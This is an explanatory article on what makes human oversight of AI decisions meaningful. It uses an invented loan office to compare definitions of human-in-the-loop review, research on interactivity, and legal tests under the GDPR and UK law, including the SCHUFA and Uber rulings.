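# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions: does the quality of review matter more than a reviewer's presence?

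## What does it mean to have a human in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI to score applicants, read scans and sort claims, and many laws and policies call for a person to be involved before the result takes effect. This person is usually called the "human in the loop".

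The phrase has more than one origin, and the person's job differs in each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses can further train the system. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They chose this definition because most regulators think that way, but they warn that it is misleading. A person can be "involved" in a decision while doing very little.

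### An invented loan office

A loan office might use a system that scores each application and recommends accepting or rejecting it. An officer sees the recommendation on a screen and can open the applicant's file with one click. The officer must click to confirm or change the recommendation before the office sends a letter to the applicant.

Two officers each review an application from someone with heavy debts and no steady income, and the system recommends rejecting both. The first officer opens the file, checks the debts against the bank statements and confirms the rejection. The second confirms without opening the file. Both rejections are right, but the office's log records only a name, a time and a click for each, so it doesn't show which officer checked the file.

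Each officer gets a loan application from a parent whose earnings dropped last year during parental leave and have since recovered. The system counts only last year's earnings and recommends rejection. The first officer finds the new payslips in the file and approves the loan. The second officer just clicks to confirm the rejection, so an applicant who is a sound borrower is turned down.

Nobody reading Monday's log could have told the two officers apart. The click shows only that someone was at the desk. A longer pause before it would show little more, since the officer might have been on the phone. To know whether an officer reviewed the recommendation, we would need to know what they would have done if it had been wrong. Monday's log can't show that, because the recommendation was right.

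The first officer's change on Tuesday was an override, which is a reviewer's decision to reject or change a system's output. The second officer was rubber-stamping on both days, which means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. An officer can agree with the system a thousand times in a row without rubber-stamping, if the officer checks each output and the system is right each time. Overrides are not always good, because an officer can also reject a sound recommendation.

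A case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager in a position similar to the second officer's. The manager uses a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as rubber-stamped. Since the manager gives some candidates a real review and others none, it makes little sense to ask whether the hiring process as a whole has human review.

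Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for including people as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise fully automated decision system. Wagner's worry was partly legal, because rules written for purely automated decisions may not apply once a person has clicked to approve them, even if that person had no effect on the outcome.

### Gate and switch

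Writers often use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, as if the terms marked how close a person is to the machine. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue against focusing on closeness and instead ask what would happen without the person.

On their account, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, and the person can step in to prevent, change or override them.

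The loan office described so far has a gate. It would have a switch instead if the letters went out automatically at five o'clock every afternoon and the officer could stop or change any letter before then. The quickest way to tell which one an office has is to see what happens when the officer goes on holiday. The letters pile up if there is a gate, but if there is a switch they go out on time without anyone having looked at them.

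Baum and Laux find the same break in a ten-step scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The human's participation is no longer necessary at step six, although on the scale the change looks like one more small increase in the machine's authority.

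It is easy to assume that the gate must be the safer design. Whether it is depends on what the officer does.

| | Officer away | Officer present but not reading | Officer reading, with time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate:** letters wait for a click | No letters leave | All letters leave, wrong ones included | Officer can correct wrong letters |
| **Switch:** letters leave at five o'clock | All letters leave, wrong ones included | All letters leave, wrong ones included | Officer can correct wrong letters |

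The two designs differ only in the first column. A gate guarantees that a reviewer is present, but what happens to the parent returning from leave then depends on whether that reviewer reads the file.

The gate does have one practical advantage over the switch, because the letter waits for as long as the officer needs, whereas a switch is worthless if there isn't enough time to use it. Wagner cites research on drivers of partly automated cars, who need about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Someone who has two seconds to prevent a crash therefore cannot act as a switch in practice. Baum and Laux accept this for automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person could still exercise control by setting its sensitivity beforehand.

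Oversight can also come after the fact. If the officer reads last week's letters on a Friday and asks for changes to the scoring, the officer is still on the loop in Baum and Laux's scheme, but can only affect future letters. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of this kind for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read the logs of an AI learning assistant that talked with 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor spotted a bad answer, the student had already received it. The course team used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

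Real organisations mix these positions. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) interviewed people who work in bank lending, where most systems still use fixed if-then rules rather than adaptive AI. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a traffic-light model that immediately approves green applications and rejects red ones. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision and is therefore a gate for those cases. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide where the data are clear, so for most green and red cases they are neither gate nor switch. There are exceptions, and one adviser recalled parents on parental leave for whom a mortgage had seemed impossible until a caseworker said to process the application manually. Whether such a bank has a human in the loop depends on which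 decision is meant.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) draw the line differently from Baum and Laux. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, they use a tool from the theory of computation to treat the machine as a program that can put questions to a human. They count a question as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and they do not count stopping the machine as a result. With no real questions, the human does "trivial monitoring", as when, in their example, a route planner shows a driver one route to accept or reject. With exactly one, whose answer becomes the output, the human performs an "endpoint action", such as choosing from several routes. With more than one, the two work in "involved interaction", as when the planner and driver work out the journey together from the start.

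If the loan officer has only two buttons, "send" and "hold", no letter leaves without a click, so for Baum and Laux the officer is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring, which they place on the loop, because the officer can stop the machine's answer but cannot replace it. Two offices could therefore both report a human on the loop, even though every letter waits for a click in one and none does in the other. Baum and Laux's definition is easier to check from outside, since the holiday test is enough, but only Chiodo and colleagues' definition separates an officer who can replace the machine's answer from one who can only hold it. An officer limited to holding letters can spare the returning parent a wrong rejection but cannot give them the loan.

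### Why a routine sign-off may supply no oversight

For Baum and Laux, a human is in the loop if the outcome causally depends on what that person does, as when a letter is sent only if an officer clicks "confirm". They define a human overseer differently, as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI brings. An officer who clicks "confirm" all day without reading is in the loop but doesn't meet this definition, because the officer isn't consciously monitoring anything and doesn't reduce the risk of a wrong letter.

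No letter goes out without the rubber-stamper's approval, but the rubber-stamper would not stop a bad one. Another officer in the five o'clock office reads every letter and, on a day when all the letters are good, changes none. That officer would have corrected a bad letter, though, and Baum and Laux think that much of effective oversight consists in exactly this. Faas and colleagues put the conclusion more bluntly, writing that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Baum is one of those colleagues, so this restates the same view and is not independent support for it.

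This conceptual argument shows that someone can be in the loop without overseeing anything, but not how often that happens. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper on hidden failures in AI systems, uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in place but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. The second loan officer may be lazy, but may equally have four hundred files to clear by the end of the day.

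Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that oversight is always a role on the loop. The first officer seems to be a clear counterexample, since that officer oversees the system from a gate, reading every file and correcting the bad recommendations. Baum and Laux reply that the officer holds two roles at once, working as part of the process at the gate and watching it from outside as overseer. They think combining the roles is permissible but risky, because a person who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to judge it. One remedy is a second overseer at another level, such as a colleague who never handles individual letters and looks only for patterns across many. Whether to speak of one role or two seems largely a matter of definition, and the point about rubber-stamping holds either way.

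### A working definition of oversight

A larger group, with members from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and other fields, set out to agree on what oversight is. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The work is often spread across an organisation. Its effectiveness lies in how far it reduces the likelihood and the severity of harms. (Baum and Laux both belong to this group too, so the two accounts fit together partly because they share authors.)

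"Deliberate" means that someone is assigned the job of oversight, with training and a place in the organisation, rather than oversight being assumed because people are present. "Spread across an organisation" matters because people in different roles see different evidence. An officer who sees one rejected parent may put it down to bad luck, whereas an analyst who looks at six months of letters could see that the system repeatedly turns down people returning from leave. They would also intervene differently, since the officer can override one applicant's rejection while the analyst can get the scoring fixed. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, names overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as interventions. Gaube and colleagues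 give a longer list that includes flagging a case, passing it to someone senior, and retraining or redesigning the system.

The part of the definition about harm is the most demanding. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to meet it, each harder than the one before. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, such as when it cannot score an application. In error detection, the person notices that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person steps in on the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, reliably enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

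Judging oversight by harm can also lead to a different verdict than judging it by how carefully the reviewer works. If the first officer reads every file with care but half of the overrides replace a sound recommendation with a poor one, few people would call that rubber-stamping, yet applicants may be no better off. Conversely, a scoring system could be so accurate that the second officer's empty clicks rarely hurt anyone. EDPS's earlier *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) tries to mark the difference by calling oversight "meaningful" if people are actively involved in a way that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if their involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The two overlap, since even "meaningful" oversight must improve decisions.

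A rule for the loan office could therefore test whether an officer took part at all (a presence test), whether the officer's review could have changed the decision for good reasons (a quality test), or whether the people and AI together produce acceptably few and mild harms (an outcome test). The second officer's click passes the presence test and fails the quality test, and whether it passes the outcome test depends on how good the scoring system is. Which test should the rule include, and can anyone outside the office check whether it has been met?

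## How does interactivity differ from interaction?

Both loan officers had an exchange with the system, since each received a recommendation and answered it with a click, but the exchanges differed in quality. Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, call the exchange "interaction" and its quality "interactivity".

In *Adjustable Properties of Visual Representations*, Parsons and Sedig (2013) distinguish interaction from interactivity in software that helps people think through difficult material, such as tools for analysing data or supporting decisions. They define interaction as the dialogue a person has with information through the tool, and interactivity as the quality of that dialogue, so a tool can be interactive and still do little to help anyone think.

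Their main example is a conversation in which the speaker mumbles and the listener can follow only by concentrating hard. If the listener can ask the speaker to talk louder and more clearly, the listener understands more with less effort. The interaction has stayed the same, because the same two people are still talking, but the interactivity has improved.

Parsons and Sedig give a second example, closer to software, in which someone uses a picture of a chemical compound to make sense of a reaction. The picture might change instantly or gradually, after one click or a series of steps, and the person may or may not be able to control the details. Parsons and Sedig count these as the same interaction, differing only in quality, because the person always acts on the picture to transform it.

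### Why the screen alone doesn't settle it

Parsons and Sedig call interactivity "emergent", meaning that it arises from a person and a tool working together and cannot be reduced to the properties of either. The person looks at the display, thinks and acts. The display then changes, which affects what the person thinks and does next. The two loan officers had identical screens, but only the first opened the file and changed the decision because of what was in it. An inspector who examined only the screen would have rated both reviews the same.

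Parsons and Sedig also call the properties of a display "relational", because the best setting depends on the person and the task as well as on the display. One such property is density, the amount of information packed into the display. Forty figures on one screen may suit an officer with ten years' experience but overwhelm a new officer in their first week. Parsons and Sedig therefore want people to be able to adjust the display themselves.

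Parsons and Sedig describe interactivity as an abstraction that doesn't correspond to any single thing people can observe, so nobody can measure it directly. They and their colleagues instead list factors that contribute to it.

### What goes into the quality of an exchange

*Human-centered interactivity of visualization tools* (Sedig, Parsons and colleagues, 2014) identifies twelve elements of a single action and its response, and five factors that matter over a whole activity. *Player–Game Interaction and Cognitive Gameplay* (Sedig, Parsons and Haworth, 2017) applies the twelve elements to videogames, with definitions that carry over easily to other on-screen interfaces.

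| Element | What can vary | Invented example from a loan screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Action:** agency | Giving a command or handling an object | Officer types "reject" or drags the file to a "reject" tray |
| Flow | One instant step or a continuous movement | Officer types an income figure or drags a slider |
| Focus | Acting on the thing itself or through something else | Officer changes the decision or changes the income figure behind it |
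| Granularity | One step or several | One click rejects, or the officer picks a reason and then commits |
| Presence | Whether the tool shows that the action exists | "Change" is a visible button or an unadvertised shortcut |
| Timing | The person's own pace or a time limit | The officer has all day or thirty seconds |
| **Response:** activation | At once, after a delay or on request | The score updates immediately, later or when the officer asks |
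| Flow | A jump or a gradual change | The score jumps to its new value or moves there gradually |
| Context | Whether the surroundings change | The file replaces the recommendation or opens beside it |
| Spread | Whether the effect stays in one place | A corrected income changes one field or every figure based on it |
| State | Whether things appear, disappear or alter | A warning appears, vanishes or changes colour |
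| Transition | Whether stages replace each other or stay visible | The new score covers the old one or sits next to it |

In several experiments that Sedig and colleagues review, the setting that made a tool easiest to use was not the best one. Svendsen built two versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs. Players who typed their moves thought harder and made fewer mistakes than players who moved the discs with a mouse. Sedig and Haworth compared two versions of a tile-swapping game, one in which tiles moved immediately and one in which they moved only after the player pressed "go". Players of the immediate version moved tiles around until they happened on a solution, while those who had to press "go" planned ahead.

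The same pattern appeared outside games. For *An Exploratory Study of Interactivity in Visualization Tools* (2010), Liang, Parsons and colleagues made four versions of a tool for exploring geometric solids, combining continuous or step-by-step actions with continuous or step-by-step responses. According to Sedig and colleagues, people scored best on a test afterwards when both actions and responses were step-by-step. Those who used the fully continuous version seemed to reflect less on what they were looking at, apparently because the tool took so little effort to use.

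Another study used tangram puzzles, in which players fit shapes into an outline. Some players dragged the shapes directly. Others had to set an arrow or an arc that showed how the shape would move, and these players learned more geometry. The researchers reasoned that people attend to whatever they have to act on, so setting an arrow or arc made players think about the movement, while dragging kept their attention on the shapes. If the same is true of reviewers, the person who designs their screen partly decides what they think about.

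The experiments show that a little friction can make people think. They don't show whether it makes people better reviewers, because no participant had to catch a wrong recommendation. The evidence is also uneven across the elements. Sedig and colleagues found no studies of how spread or state affects players' thinking. They offer the elements as a vocabulary for designers and don't claim to predict the effect of any particular setting.

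The factors for whole activities concern what a person can do over many steps. Parsons and Sedig list the number and diversity of the available actions, how well those actions work together, and how well they fit the display, the task and the person. They also include the kinds of action a tool offers, such as looking up information, annotating it, modifying it or inserting something new. The last factor is how far people can adjust the tool to suit themselves.

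For the parent returning from leave, the kind of action the officer can take probably matters most. An officer who can only view the system's figures sees that income fell. One who can annotate the file could at least record that parental leave caused the fall, and one who can add the new payslips could correct the figure.

Nobody knows how much of each factor is enough. *Interactivity Factors in Visualization-Based Exploratory Search*, a master's thesis that Parsons supervised, describes diversity, complementarity and fitness as "still relatively unexplored". For instance, it is unclear how many different actions a tool should support or which ones work well together.

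The definition is about a person and a tool together, but most items on the list describe what the tool offers. The second loan officer could have had a screen that did well on every item and still have confirmed the rejection without reading anything.

### Rafaeli's account: replies that build on replies

The communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli proposed a different definition in 1988, which InterPARES's glossary entry *interactivity* gives in full. He defined interactivity as the extent to which a third or later message in an exchange depends on how earlier messages referred to still earlier ones. In other words, an exchange is interactive to the extent that each side replies to the conversation so far and not just to the last remark.

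Jensen's 1998 survey of definitions, *'Interactivity'*, describes the three levels of Rafaeli's scale. At the lowest level, which Jensen calls two-way communication and others call non-interactive, messages travel in both directions but need not respond to each other. At the reactive level, a message responds to an earlier one, and at the interactive level, it responds to a whole sequence of earlier messages.

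Suppose the loan officer can question the scoring system. If the officer asks about income while the system sends a routine notice about tomorrow's maintenance, messages have gone both ways, but neither responds to the other. If the system answers a question about the applicant's income and then one about debts, the exchange is reactive, because each answer depends only on the question just before it. It becomes interactive if the officer mentions that the applicant was on leave, and the system replies that the income figure it gave earlier covers those months, so both that figure and the debt ratio calculated from it are misleading.

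An outside inspector could apply Rafaeli's account with only a full transcript, while Parsons and Sedig's account provides no such document. But Rafaeli's scale measures how well the messages connect, not whether the exchange does any good. An officer and a system could build on each other's messages while both rely on the wrong year's earnings. The scale also misses thinking that produces no message. If an officer reads the whole file in silence and then clicks once, the transcript would contain only a recommendation and a click, even though the review was careful.

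### Features, process or perception

Rafaeli called interactivity "an underdefined concept" in 1988, and later writers have proposed more definitions without agreeing on one. Aigner (2011), in *Understanding the Role and Value of Interaction*, borrows Stromer-Galley's distinction between interactivity as a product and as a process. As a product, it is a property of the tool, so a screen with more ways to change the view is more interactive. As a process, it is what happens when people use the tool, including their goals and circumstances.

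Other researchers look at how the exchange seems to the person having it. *Digital Interactivity* draws on Kiousis (2002) and includes how fast and flexible the medium seems to users and how "near" they feel. In *Defining interactivity*, Downes and McMillan (2000) interviewed ten people who worked in or taught interactive communication. They arrived at six dimensions that mix these approaches, including direction of communication, level of control and perceived purpose.

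Quiring and Schweiger (2008), in *Interactivity*, propose a single framework that separates what people and systems observably do, how people judge their situation, and what meaning passes between them. In their view a machine cannot exchange meaning, so when someone uses a system, meaning passes between that person and the system's developers, mostly in one direction. They wrote this long before chatbots could hold a conversation, but it describes a scoring system rather well. An officer who disputes a score is disputing a choice the system's developers made, and the developers won't hear the complaint unless someone passes it on.

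Scholars still disagree about what "interactivity" means. Stang's (2022) encyclopedia entry, *Interactivity*, focuses on how they have struggled to define the term consistently. *Critical Interactivity* (2025) proposes another version of the concept for data visualisation, concerned with how a chart's authors and viewers share authority. *What is Interaction for Data Visualization?* attributes confusion in that field to the lack of an agreed definition of "interaction" as well. A rule that required "interactivity" without defining it would let each office choose a definition its screen already met.

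### Three screens that end in one click

The loan office could try out three screens on the returning parent's application. With each screen, the officer would finish by clicking to confirm or change the recommendation, and the log would record the same name, time and click.

The plain screen shows the recommendation and a link to the file. The slider screen shows the score with a coloured bar for each factor, and the officer can drag last year's income up or down and watch the score change. The evidence screen first shows the applicant's payslips and bank statements and prompts the officer to type in the current income. The system then displays an explanation that its figure is lower because it used last year's earnings. The officer can respond that the applicant was on leave, and the system recalculates and marks which of its earlier figures no longer hold.

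| How to judge | Plain screen | Slider screen | Evidence screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| By features | Few controls | Most controls | Some controls |
| By perception | Probably feels dull | Probably feels lively | Could feel like paperwork |
| By Rafaeli's levels | Hardly an exchange at all | Reactive | Interactive |
| By quality, for this applicant | Good only if the officer opens the file | Good only if the officer already knows what is wrong | Good if the officer has time to use it |

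The slider screen does best on the first two rows but falls short on the third. Each new score depends only on the slider's latest position, so the exchange is still reactive after a hundred drags. Rafaeli's definition barely applies to the plain screen, where the only two messages are the recommendation and the click.

Two studies that Aigner cites suggest that judging by perception is risky. In one, people preferred worse visualisations they could interact with to better ones they couldn't. In the other, people preferred an interactive learning environment, but the study gave no sign that they learned more from it. An office that asked its staff which screen felt most interactive might well choose the one with sliders, even if another would help them review decisions better.

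The bottom row follows Parsons and Sedig, and its entries depend on the officer. An officer who always reads the file will do well with the plain screen. The sliders would help an officer who has already seen the new payslips, because dragging the income to its current level shows how much the old figure mattered, but nothing on that screen would lead an officer to the payslips. The evidence screen shows the payslips, but an officer with hundreds of files to clear might type in any number to get past it.

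### When a good tool makes a poor check

Parsons, Sedig and Liang wrote about tools for visualising data, learning and playing games, and Rafaeli and Jensen wrote about media. None of this work is about overseeing AI, so using it to judge oversight is an inference. The inference has some support, because reviewing a loan means making a decision with the help of software, and Parsons and Sedig say that their framework covers decision support. But they assume that the tool is there to help with the person's task, whereas a reviewer's task is partly to find out whether the tool is wrong.

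The difference matters because Parsons and Sedig want a good tool to achieve a "strong coupling", in which person and tool form a joint cognitive system, with some of the thinking done in the person's head and some through the display. They also observe that, from the user's point of view, the display is the information. That does little harm to someone exploring an accurate map of climate data, but a reviewer who sees the applicant only through the display has no way of noticing what it leaves out. The slider screen, for example, has no bar for parental leave. If the tangram researchers were right that people attend to what they act on, an hour with the sliders would focus the officer on the same factors the system already uses.

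Baum and Laux distinguish two ways a person's judgment can relate to a system. In a complementary arrangement, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment independently, and the system only adds information. In a hybrid arrangement, the judgment could not have had the same content without the system, because the person thinks using the system's way of representing things. They stress that the distinction is a matter of degree. Whether the person works at a gate or a switch is a separate question.

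Their complementary example at a gate is a judge who weighs a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending alongside the law and the facts of the case. Their hybrid example is a surgeon whose view of the patient includes computer-generated tissue boundaries that no one could see unaided. At a switch, the complementary example is a warehouse operator who watches robots on camera and uses their own judgment to decide when to step in.

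In the remaining case, the one that bears on oversight, a clinician in intensive care supervises a system that raises alerts about patients. The clinician can override the system's priorities or change its thresholds. After long use, however, the clinician has absorbed the system's criteria for which patients are in danger, and these shape the clinician's judgment even when overruling an alert. Baum and Laux call this arrangement "normatively precarious" because effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system, and long use has eroded that independence. Attention, skill and constant engagement with the screen do not help the clinician catch a kind of danger that the system does not check for and the clinician no longer looks for.

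Parsons and Sedig's joint cognitive system and Baum and Laux's hybrid arrangement seem much the same, and both ideas draw on the same research on thinking that extends beyond the head. Designers of analysis tools therefore hope to build something close to what Baum and Laux worry about in an overseer. The case of the intensive-care clinician is a thought experiment, though, and Baum and Laux do not measure how much independence such a clinician would lose.

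Reviewers don't need to keep their distance from software. An officer who never opens the file is independent of the system in a sense, but is no use as a reviewer. A surgeon who switched off the overlay to gain independence would lose sight of the boundaries it showed. The important thing seems to be which information the person engages with closely. The officer using the evidence screen works hard, but mostly on payslips and bank statements that the scoring system didn't produce. The officer using the slider screen is just as busy, but everything there comes from the score. Even the evidence screen would lose its advantage if the scoring system chose which documents to show.

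This suggests keeping the distinction between interaction and interactivity but dropping the assumption that tighter coupling always means higher quality, which the definition does not require. If quality means how well the exchange supports the task, and the task is to catch errors, then a screen that makes the officer stop and look elsewhere can have the higher interactivity. Baum and Laux propose something similar for people who must both run a process and oversee it. The system would show when the person's working judgment disagrees with an independent benchmark, giving the person a reason to look again. The benchmark must come from outside the system under review, or the officer would only be comparing the score with itself.

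Baum and Laux's distinction also suggests a rough check, in which an office hides the score and asks the officer to decide from the documents alone. If the officer can still give a reasoned answer, they have kept some independent judgment. Otherwise, they may have been agreeing with the system for months without being able to disagree. Baum and Laux leave open how to measure where a person falls between the two.

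## What do laws require of a human reviewer?

Legislators and regulators have had to decide how much a reviewer must do before the review counts, although none of the laws described here mentions "interactivity". In data protection law, a decision that a person has meaningfully reviewed falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not a person reviews each decision.

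Suppose the loan office lets the system send every letter unreviewed, while a trained analyst watches for patterns and can stop the system at any time. That arrangement might satisfy the AI Act, but the decision in each letter would still be solely automated under data protection law.

### A review that changes which rules apply

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the loan office's rejections would be covered if nobody reviewed them.

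An organisation may take such decisions without human involvement only if they are necessary for a contract with the person affected, authorised by EU or national law, or based on that person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore involves human reviewers at two points. Someone who reviews the case before the decision can keep it out of Article 22, while someone who reviews an automated decision afterwards, at the applicant's request, is a safeguard. Most of the legal argument concerns the earlier review, because if any click counted as a review, an office could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to approve cases without examining them.

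LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) reports that guidelines adopted by the European data protection authorities in 2017 treat a decision as solely automated unless the human part is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still falls under Article 22.

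The guidelines also give an example of a review that does count, quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University blog. In it, a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account when making the final decision. The officer who found the parent's new payslips reviewed the case in this way.

### When the decision happens before the reviewer sees it

A person who reviews a decision at the end of a process may be too late to affect it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision.

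The Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

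If our loan office bought its scores from a bureau and its officers followed them almost every time, the bureau could therefore fall under Article 22 even though an officer clicked on every file. The Court didn't set a percentage of scores that officers must follow before they "draw strongly" on them. A percentage would be a poor guide anyway, because the phrase concerns how much officers rely on the score, which is much harder to see from outside than how often they agree with it.

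### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts after deciding that the drivers had committed fraud. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber called the deactivations final. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam to find out what data Uber had used and how it had reached its decisions.

Whether a person had reviewed drivers' cases affected what Uber had to tell them. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether this right covers every automated decision or only those under Article 22.

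In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that people had been meaningfully involved in Uber's decisions to deactivate accounts, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court accepted Uber's explanation of its process. Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account.

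The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises its reasoning. Uber said that members of a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case, but it did not show that their work was much more than purely symbolic. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling as rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

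The two courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same arrangement. The district court relied on a description of the process, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence of what the team had done. Uber described more safeguards than most organisations have, with a specialised team, protocols and a requirement that two people agree, but these did not show whether the team had ever cleared a driver the software had flagged.

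The reviewers in Kraków may have studied trip records closely without phoning anyone, so the ruling doesn't prove that they were rubber-stamping. But Uber was the party that could have shown that their review was careful, and it didn't. The loan office would have the same trouble if a rejected applicant sued, because its log contains only a name, a time and a click.

The appeal court ruled on the same day in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted to know about, among other things, a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used such profiles in its automated decisions. The case resembles the SCHUFA case more than the Kraków dispute, because a score can determine how much work a driver gets without anyone issuing a formal decision.

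Later, in August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention". CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one on the case, lists these as temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It does not list permanent deactivation for fraud, the kind at issue in the appeal ruling. Since the authority found no human review in the decisions it fined, the case gives little guidance on how good a review must be. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal.

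### The UK's definition and the regulator's five criteria

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if "no meaningful human involvement" went into it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

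Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it did give ministers the power to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or don't count. Until they use it, the most detailed account is the draft guidance that the UK regulator, the ICO, published on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a human reviewer should meet five criteria:

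- assess and review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The second, third and fourth criteria describe the reviewer's position, and an inspector could largely check them from job descriptions, training records and a look at the screen. The other two describe what the reviewer does with a particular case. The officer who clicks all day without opening a file may have full authority and excellent training, and so may meet three of the criteria.

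"Actual impact" is more sensibly read as requiring that the review be able to change the result. The ICO's remarks on authority and timing support this reading. When the careful officer checked a file and confirmed a sound rejection, the outcome was the same as it would have been without the officer. If impact meant changing the result, a decision would count as solely automated whenever a careful reviewer confirmed a correct recommendation.

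The last criterion has a gap if read literally. The system rejected the parent because it counted only last year's earnings. An officer who takes into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based" might study those earnings carefully and confirm the rejection, because the new payslips were not part of that data. The ICO probably doesn't intend this, since the reviewer in one of its recruitment examples also has CVs and other material that the tool did not supply. The European guidelines are clearer because they mention "other factors".

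The ICO says the reviewer should apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". It does not accept occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If a supervisor at the loan office checks one letter in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated, though spot checks could still be a good way to find faults in the scoring.

The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. An analyst who reads last week's letters is too late. An officer who can stop letters before they are sent automatically at five o'clock could be in time, but only for the letters the officer reviews. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone applies.

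Organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved, though the ICO doesn't specify what that record should contain. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example doesn't mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late or could have decided against a warning. A record without these details could look the same if the manager had only skimmed the figures before signing the letter.

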